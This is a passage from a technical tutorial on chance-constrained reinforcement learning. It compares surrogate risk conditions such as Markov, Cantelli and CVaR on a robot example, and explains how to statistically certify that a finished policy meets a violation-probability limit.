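Apart from boundary cases, this is the same as requiring that the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst δ fraction of episodes, is at most d. Setting τ = 0 gives Markov's condition, so CVaR is never stricter than Markov. It is never stricter than Cantelli either, because Cantelli's argument uses (1 + z)², which is never below max(1 + 2z, 0). *A Sigmoidal Approximation for Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Programs* (2020) states that the Bernstein condition is also always at least as strict as CVaR.

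CVaR is the tightest convex surrogate among conditions built from a single generating function. *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2022) considers limits on the probability of violation that must hold for every distribution close to the observed data. In that setting, CVaR is the best approximation in a class with few parameters, but the best member of a larger family of convex approximations is exact.

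"Convex" also means convex in a vector of decisions, such as the amounts to invest in different assets, and requires the overrun to be a convex function of those decisions. This convexity doesn't carry over to mixtures of policies. With d = 20 and δ = 0.05, suppose policy A always has a total of 19, and policy B has a total of 40 in 2.5% of episodes and 0 in the rest. Their CVaRs are 19 and 20, so both meet the limit of 20. If a coin toss chooses between them, the worst 5% of episodes consist of 1.25% with a total of 40 and 3.75% with a total of 19. The mixture's CVaR is therefore 24.25, which exceeds the limit, although its probability of going over budget is only 1.25%.

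When the state includes the running total, the CVaR condition for a fixed τ is linear in the occupancy measure. The exact constraint is then also linear in it, so replacing that constraint with CVaR gains no convexity.

### One robot, six permitted means

The table compares the conditions for the storeroom robot. The third column gives the true probability of 20 scrapes at the permitted mean. In the last column, scrapes come in runs. The 100 turns form ten aisles of ten, and in each aisle the robot scrapes at every turn or at none, independently of the other aisles.

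| Condition | Permitted mean, independent turns | True risk at that mean | Permitted mean, runs of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov | 1.0 | 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.0 |
| Hoeffding | 7.8 | 0.00008 | None |
| Cantelli | 8.1 | 0.00014 | 1.8 |
| Chernoff | 11.5 | 0.009 | 2.0 |
| CVaR | 12.7 | 0.026 | 3.5 |
| Exact | 13.7 | 0.05 | 3.7 |

For independent turns, C has a binomial distribution. The probability of at least 20 scrapes is 0.050 at p = 0.1367, which gives the exact mean of 13.7. With runs, the bumper fails if the robot scrapes through at least two of the ten aisles. This has probability 0.05 when the robot has a 0.0368 probability of scraping through each aisle.

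Conditions that use more information about the distribution of C are less restrictive. CVaR comes closest to the original constraint in both cases, but computing it requires the whole upper tail of that distribution, which is usually enough to calculate the violation probability directly.

### When costs are not independent

Costs along a trajectory are rarely independent. A robot that has turned into a narrow aisle will probably still be there at the next step. The policy can also create dependence. If it slows the robot down after 15 scrapes, later costs depend on earlier ones, and this dependence makes the robot safer.

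Positive dependence between turns makes a naive Hoeffding margin unsafe. Suppose the designer treats the 100 turns as independent and permits a mean of 7.8, but the scrapes come in runs of ten. The probability of scraping through at least two aisles is then about 0.18, more than three times the limit. Cantelli's condition also fails if the designer sums the variances of single turns and omits the covariances. Nemirovski calls the independence assumption the "actual bottleneck" of the Bernstein approximation.

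The martingale version of Hoeffding's inequality, due to Azuma, drops the assumption. After each step, an observer can update the forecast of the episode's total, E[C | history]. Let bₜ be the width of the interval within which this forecast can move at step t. Then

Pr(C − E[C] ≥ k) ≤ exp(−2k²/Σₜ bₜ²).

With independent turns, each bₜ is 1 and the margin is 12.2, as before. With runs of ten, the first turn in an aisle can move the forecast by 10 and the other nine cannot move it. The sum of the bₜ² is then 10 × 10² = 1,000 and the margin is 38.7. This exceeds the budget of 20, so no policy can pass.

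The margin can be even larger if a single early event, such as a damaged wheel, can decide whether every later turn causes a scrape. In that case bₜ can be as large as the number of turns left, which gives a margin of about 712 for a total that can never exceed 100. The martingale bound is useful when the effects of past events fade quickly, so that one step changes the forecast only slightly.

### CVaR of a violation count

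The joint chance constraint from the earlier sections is a budget on the violation count N. It might seem that CVaR, as the tightest convex surrogate, would improve on the union bound. For the natural condition, "the CVaR of N is at most 1", it doesn't:

- If Pr(N ≥ 1) ≤ δ, the worst δ fraction of episodes includes every episode with a violation. The CVaR is therefore E[N]/δ, and requiring it to be at most 1 is the same as requiring E[N] ≤ δ.
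- If Pr(N ≥ 1) > δ, each of the worst episodes contains at least one violation. The CVaR is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if no episode contains more than one.

In the boundary case of the second point, a policy can satisfy the constraint while committing exactly one violation in every episode, because its CVaR is 1. The designer can exclude such a policy by imposing E[N] ≤ δ directly, which is the union-bound surrogate.

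Capping the count N at 1 gives the exact condition E[min(N, 1)] ≤ δ, because min(N, 1) equals the total one-time cost of the episode.

Capping the cost also works for a general budget d. The CVaR of min(C, d) is below d exactly when Pr(C ≥ d) < δ, because then and only then the worst δ fraction of episodes includes some that stay under the budget. But the cap is not a convex function, so this condition is outside Nemirovski and Shapiro's family. The agent also needs the running total to know when it has reached the cap.

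### Certifying the probability itself

Recent work tries to avoid surrogates altogether. Yi and colleagues object that CVaR may be conservative and does not solve the original problem, but their own method has to estimate the violation probability of every policy separately. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* shares two of its authors with that work and replaces the separate checks with a calculation that covers all policies at once. It applies to discounted total costs over an infinite horizon and works as follows:

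1. Choose a last step H late enough that the discounted costs after it can add only a small, known amount. Subtract this amount from the budget.
2. Divide the rest of the budget into small units. Round the starting budget down and every cost up, so that the rounded process runs out of budget whenever the true one does.
3. Let q(s, b, h) be the probability of running out of budget by step H, starting in state s at step h with b units left. It is 1 if the budget has run out. Otherwise, it is the average of q over the possible next states, with the cost of the current action subtracted from b.
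4. Since the transition probabilities are unknown, sample each state-action pair n times and form a set of plausible distributions for its next state. At each stage of the recursion, use the distribution in the set that makes q largest. The result, called the certificate, is an upper bound on the true violation probability whenever the sets contain the true distributions.
5. Among the policies whose certificate is below δ by a small margin, choose the one with the highest estimated reward.

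The sets in step 4 describe the environment, not any particular policy. If they are all correct, the certificate is valid for every policy at once, including one the designer picks after seeing the data, so the designer does not need to allow for errors in exponentially many separate tests.

The paper proves that, with high probability, the chosen policy meets the original limit. Its reward is within ε of the best policy that keeps a safety margin of ρ under the rounded test, plus any error made by the planner. The required number of samples grows as

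|S| |A| · [1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)],

apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for the number of possible next states, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The first term is the price of estimating rewards and the second of certifying safety close to the limit. A matching lower bound shows that no method can do much better on this class of problems. The requirement of Yi and colleagues grows with the square of the number of states.

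The guarantee covers only deterministic policies and assumes that each state-action pair has few possible next states. It also assumes a planner that can find the best certified policy, which is an NP-hard problem. In the experiments, the planner went through lists of 256 and 145 policies. Rounding can make the method reject a good policy whose total often ends just below the budget. If no policy passes, the method returns none.

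For randomised policies, the paper offers a policy-gradient method followed by a safety test on new episodes. The method guarantees only an approximate local solution. Training took 168 million simulated episodes on a problem with eight decision states. The selected policy met the limit and earned 4.30, compared with 4.51 for the best randomised policy found by a numerical search.

### What the Markov surrogate lost in two benchmarks

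The same experiments measure how much reward is lost by using the Markov condition. In one benchmark, the agent controls a battery in a simulated power grid, where the discounted total of line overloads may exceed 0.30 with probability at most 0.15. By Markov's inequality, keeping the mean at or below 0.045 guarantees this. The other benchmark is an artificial task in which the agent chooses a safe or a risky action at each of eight states.

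| Benchmark | Best policy under the exact limit | With the Markov condition | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 4.464 | 4.455 | 0.2% |
| Artificial task | 4.404 | 3.908 | 11% |

The battery figure is the best result that random mixtures of the listed policies can achieve under the Markov condition when the model is known. The artificial-task figure comes from a policy learned with eight million samples per state-action pair, so estimation error should account for very little of the gap.

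The structure of the artificial task explains much of its loss. The only cost is 1, incurred in a bad state that the agent can visit at most once. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a budget of 0.50, a visit exceeds the budget only if it occurs by step 13. The Markov condition counts a visit at step t as 2 × 0.95ᵗ violations. This count falls from 1.9 at step 1 to about 1.03 at step 13, and it is still 0.98 at step 14, when a visit is within the budget.

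The surrogate also needed more data to return a policy. In the battery task, the certificate method returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials with 1,500 samples per state-action pair. The Markov method, which used the same sets of plausible distributions, returned none with 10,000 samples and returned one in every trial only with 20,000 or more. With 3,500 samples or fewer, however, the certificate method never did better than the best single policy under the Markov condition. It found the best policy in all 60 trials with 5,000 samples per pair, or 4.4 million in total.

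### Caution as the price of partial knowledge

Surrogates are easiest to justify when the designer knows little about the costs. A designer who can bound only the mean cannot calculate the exact probability, and Markov's condition is the best available. Likewise, Cantelli's condition is the best available to a designer who knows only the mean and variance.

Surrogates can also make optimisation easier. The Markov condition works with any algorithm for constrained MDPs, doesn't require a running total, and gives the agent a signal from every cost. Shen and colleagues replace their joint constraint with a discounted expected cost so that existing algorithms can train their flipping-based policies.

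Analytical conditions have a further advantage at very small risk limits, because the size of the resulting optimisation problem does not depend on δ. Nemirovski and Shapiro compare them with the scenario approach, which samples possible outcomes and requires the decision to satisfy the constraint in all of them. With 200 decision variables, a risk limit of δ = 0.01 and 99% confidence, the standard formula requires 285,063 samples, and this number grows at least in proportion to 1/δ.

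CVaR is harder to justify as a mere substitute for the probability. Nemirovski points out that it rarely has a closed form, and that estimating it by simulation becomes impractical when δ is very small. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) says that a CVaR estimated from samples may not guarantee that the limit is met. *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) says that CVaR is often overly conservative in practice, with much higher costs than methods that represent the violation by a binary variable.

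CVaR is especially strict when rare outcomes are very large. If a crash costs 10,000 and happens in 1% of episodes, the average over the worst 5% is at least 2,000, so the policy fails any ordinary budget even though its risk is well below δ = 0.05. *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) notes that the condition can become vacuous if the cost can be infinite. A designer may want this strictness because the chance constraint treats overruns of 1 and 10,000 alike. CVaR is then a requirement in its own right, and the policy gives up reward in exchange for protection against large overruns.

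How much the Markov condition gives up depends mainly on the ratio

E[C] / (d · Pr(C ≥ d))

for the policies the designer would like to use. The ratio is 1 if every episode costs either nothing or exactly d, and the surrogate then loses nothing. It rises when violating episodes go far over the budget and when safe episodes use up part of it. At the exact limit, the storeroom robot has a ratio of 13.7 with independent scrapes and 3.7 with runs of ten. In both cases, most of the scrapes happen in episodes that stay below 20.

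## Checking that a finished policy meets the limit

Training with either the exact constraint or a surrogate produces an estimate of the violation probability. The estimate comes from a limited number of episodes or an approximate model, and it may describe an average over training instead of the final policy. The designer has to test the finished policy on new episodes to find out whether it satisfies Pr(N ≥ 1) ≤ δ.

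### The test

1. Freeze the policy in the form in which it will run, including any randomness in its actions.
2. Choose the number of test episodes, n, in advance. Run them independently, with starting states drawn as they will be in use.
3. Count the episodes with at least one violation, k.
4. Calculate an upper confidence bound U on the violation probability, and accept the policy if U ≤ δ.

The exact binomial bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, is the value of U that solves

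Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ (n choose j) Uʲ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05.

If the true risk were U, the chance of seeing k or fewer violating episodes would be 5%. The procedure gives a bound below the true risk at most 5% of the time, whatever that risk is. U is the 0.95 quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which statistical software can compute.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) applies this bound to policies that a buyer can run but not inspect. An episode fails if its total safety cost exceeds 100 or if the agent does not complete its task, so a policy cannot pass by giving up early. The paper tests twelve policies on simulated robots, with 10,000 episodes each and a failure limit of 5%, and only two pass. One car policy failed in 4.60% of episodes but was rejected because the upper bound on its failure probability was 5.10%. A plain 95% bound on the same data would be just under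 5%, but the paper's bound is higher because it allows for testing each policy under nine noise settings.

### How many episodes it takes

If no test episode contains a violation, the equation reduces to (1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so the designer needs n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − δ) test episodes, or roughly 3/δ, for U to be at most δ.

| Risk limit δ | Episodes needed with no violation | Episodes needed with one violation | Hoeffding's inequality, no violation |
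|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 93 | 600 |
| 0.001 | About 3,000 | About 4,740 | About 1.5 million |
| 0.000001 | About 3 million | About 4.7 million | About 1.5 trillion |

*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) advises against using Hoeffding's inequality for probabilities because it needs too many samples. The paper also rejects the textbook interval based on the normal distribution, which can miss the true value more often than its stated confidence level allows. With no observed violations, that interval has zero width, so a single safe episode would appear to prove that the risk is zero.

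The table lists the fewest episodes that can pass a policy, and a good policy can easily fail a test that short. With 59 episodes, a policy with a true risk of 0.01 has a 45% chance of at least one violation. The best policy under the exact constraint often has a risk of exactly δ. When it does, it fails a 95% test at least 95% of the time, however many episodes the designer runs.

The designer therefore has to train for a lower limit than the one to be certified. For a certified limit of 0.05, a policy with a true risk of 0.025 needs about 540 test episodes to have a 90% chance of passing, and one with a risk of 0.04 needs about 3,800. A longer test lets the designer train closer to the certified limit, which increases the expected reward. For the two-route robot, the expected reward is 5.5 at a risk of 0.025, 6.4 at 0.04 and 7 at the full limit.

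### What 200 episodes can establish

Chen and colleagues evaluated each of their Lunar Lander policies on 200 episodes, with δ = 0.05. A test of this size gives the following 95% upper bounds:

| Violating episodes out of 200 | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 8.3% |

With 200 test episodes, a policy must be safe in at least 98% of them for us to conclude that its risk is at most 5%. In the Lunar Lander experiment, the best method was safe in 95.3% of episodes on average over ten training runs, or about nine violations per 200 episodes. A single policy with that result could have a true risk of almost 8%. Pooling all 2,000 episodes gives an upper bound of about 5.6%, but only on the average risk of the ten policies. The results are therefore consistent with the 5% limit but don't establish that the policies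 meet it.

### Stopping early

Updating the bound after every episode and stopping as soon as the policy passes makes it more likely that a policy that exceeds the limit will pass. Suppose the designer runs 59 episodes and, after seeing one violation, adds 34 more, hoping to pass with one violation in 93. With this option, a policy with a risk of 0.05 passes 7.5% of the time instead of at most 5%. If the designer keeps adding episodes indefinitely, a policy with a risk just above the limit will almost certainly pass at some point.

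Budde and colleagues describe a similar error in software that samples until a confidence interval is narrow enough. Of the ten tools they surveyed that choose the number of samples this way, only two used a sound method by default.

The sequential probability ratio test allows early stopping without this problem. The designer specifies an unacceptable risk, such as 0.05, and a clearly acceptable one, such as 0.025, and the test compares how likely the results so far are under each. With a 5% chance of accepting a policy at the unacceptable risk and a 10% chance of rejecting one at the acceptable risk, the test needs about 300 episodes on average for a policy with a risk of 0.025, compared with 540 for the fixed-length test. These error probabilities don't apply to policies with risks between the two values.

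### Errors that make a policy look safe

- **Averaging safe steps.** A policy with two violations in every 100-step episode is safe in 98% of steps and in no episodes. One sign of this error is a safety rate that is impossible for the number of episodes. With 200 episodes, the rate must be a multiple of 0.5%.
- **Reporting a discounted cost as a probability.** Because of the discount, the reported value is lower than the share of violating episodes in the same data.
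- **Choosing a checkpoint and testing it on the same episodes.** Suppose training saves 100 versions of a policy, each with a true risk of 0.06, and the designer tests each on 200 episodes. A version chosen in advance passes with a probability of 0.6%, but the probability that at least one passes is about 47%. The apparent safety of the winner usually disappears on new episodes. The designer can test the winner again on a fresh set, or divide the 5% error by 100, which raises the minimum from 59 safe episodes to 149.
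- **Averaging over training.** The average over training can meet the limit while many of the individual policies break it, as with the robot that alternated between the two routes. Testing the saved versions separately reveals the alternation.
- **Testing one part of a mixture.** If the designer tests only the safer policy in a mixture, the result is too good. In the two-route example, the long route would pass any test, although the robot takes the short route half the time. The test has to repeat the random choice in every episode, with the same odds. Recording which policy ran makes any difference in their violation rates visible.

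### Bayesian model checking during and after training

Statistical model checking uses simulated runs to estimate the probability that a system satisfies a formal specification. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) was an early paper to combine a Bayesian version of it with reinforcement learning. The method starts by treating every probability of a safe episode as equally likely. After s safe and v violating episodes, the belief about this probability is a beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and v + 1. The confidence that the policy is safe enough is the share of this distribution above the required probability.

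The algorithm also uses this confidence during training. While the confidence is below the required level, the algorithm only reduces violations. Above that level, it gives the reward more weight as the confidence rises. In one experiment, an agent had to follow a moving particle closely but stay within a fixed limit on close approaches in at least 85% of episodes, with 98% confidence. It narrowly met this requirement. A version that used the observed success rate instead of the confidence was safer than necessary and earned less reward.

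Belzner and Wirsing warn against relying on the confidence calculated during training, because it comes from a policy that keeps changing. In a second task, avoiding a moving obstacle, this confidence was too low at first because the early policies were poor. They therefore froze the policy every 1,000 episodes and tested it separately on up to 1,000 new episodes.

That separate test can still give wrong verdicts too often for some policies, because it checks the confidence after every episode and stops once it is high or low enough. In the obstacle task, a policy had to avoid violations with a probability of at least 90%, and the required confidence was 98%. If the first test episode contains a violation, the calculated probability that the policy is safe enough falls to 0.1² = 0.01, and the test rejects it immediately. A policy with a true risk of 5% meets the limit but has a 5% chance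 of being rejected after one episode, although Belzner and Wirsing want wrong verdicts in at most 2% of cases. Their confidence is correct on average over policies drawn from the prior, which treats a risk of 90% as no less likely than one of 5%, but not for every individual policy.

Later work has applied similar checks to models learned from data. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) puts a Clopper-Pearson interval around each transition probability and finds a policy whose guarantee holds for all values within the intervals. If each interval is wrong with probability at most β, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − β|S|²|A|, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With 2,500 states and 50 actions, 95% confidence requires β to be about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

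*RECREG* (2026) uses model checking during learning to decide whether the agent may take its chosen action. The risk in the learned model can be calculated exactly or estimated from sampled paths. Estimating it to within 0.005 with 95% confidence takes about 74,000 paths, and any error in the learned model adds to that margin. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) addresses repeated checking with a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value. The designer can therefore look at the results after every sample without invalidating that guarantee.

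### Very small risk limits

At ten minutes per episode, 3 million episodes take 57 years of running time. In a simulator, importance sampling can reduce the number of episodes needed. The designer makes violations more frequent, then weights each one by the ratio of its true probability to its probability in the altered simulation.

Suppose a robot slips with probability 0.000001 per episode. The designer raises this to 0.1 in simulation and gives each slip a weight of 0.00001. A thousand episodes then contain about 100 slips, enough to estimate the true probability with a standard error of about 10% of its value. Ordinary simulation would need 100 million episodes for the same accuracy.

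This works only if the designer can change the simulator's random events and calculate the ratios. Every violation possible in the original system must also be possible in the altered one, and no violation should have a very large weight. Suppose the robot can also fail through a sensor fault with probability 0.00001, and the designer changes only the slips. There is a 99% chance that the fault won't occur in a thousand episodes. If it doesn't, the estimate will be about 11 times too low, with no sign of a problem. The binomial bound also doesn't apply when the weights are unequal, so the designer needs a bound for weighted averages.

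Another method, splitting, copies episodes that come close to danger and continues each copy with new random events. A probability of one in a million can then be estimated as the product of six probabilities of 0.1, one for each step toward the failure. The simulator must be able to restart from a saved state, and splitting only helps when danger builds up gradually.

### From the model to the real system

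All of these tests measure the risk in the system that produced the episodes. A grid treats all positions in a cell alike, and Schmid and colleagues prove that the resulting loss of safety in the continuous system is at most

B = T · h · M · v · w,

where T is the number of steps, M the number of cells, v the volume of the largest cell and w the greatest distance between two points in the same cell. The constant h limits how quickly the probability density of the next state can change with the current state. To guarantee a risk of at most δ in the continuous system, the designer lowers the limit on the grid to δ − B. If B is 0.02, for example, a limit of 0.05 becomes 0.03. This is possible only if B is smaller than δ, so the grid may have to be finer.

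The bound can be extremely loose. For the paper's delivery robot, T is 15, M · v is close to the map's area of 100, w is about 0.28, and the noise in the robot's position makes h about 24. B is then roughly 10,000, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Reducing B below the paper's risk limit of 0.4 would take on the order of a trillion cells instead of 2,500.

Simulating the continuous system gives a more useful figure. In the earlier vehicle example, which required 90% safety, the loss was 3.65 percentage points. The designer can require about 94% on the grid, compute a new policy and simulate again, as long as the final test uses new episodes.

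The simulator may differ from the real system. GS and colleagues repeated their tests with noise in the observations and actions. A car policy trained with a cost limit exceeded its safety budget in 3.7% of episodes without noise, 4.0% with 5% noise in its actions, and 18.5% with 5% noise in its observations. With the observation noise, the car also failed to complete its task in 83% of episodes. Testing a policy only in a noise-free simulator therefore doesn't bound its risk with a poor sensor.

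The binomial test also works on the physical system, where it needs no model. At δ = 0.05, 59 deliveries without a violation are enough if they cover the conditions the robot will face. At δ = 0.001, the designer needs about 3,000, and must start again after any change to the policy.
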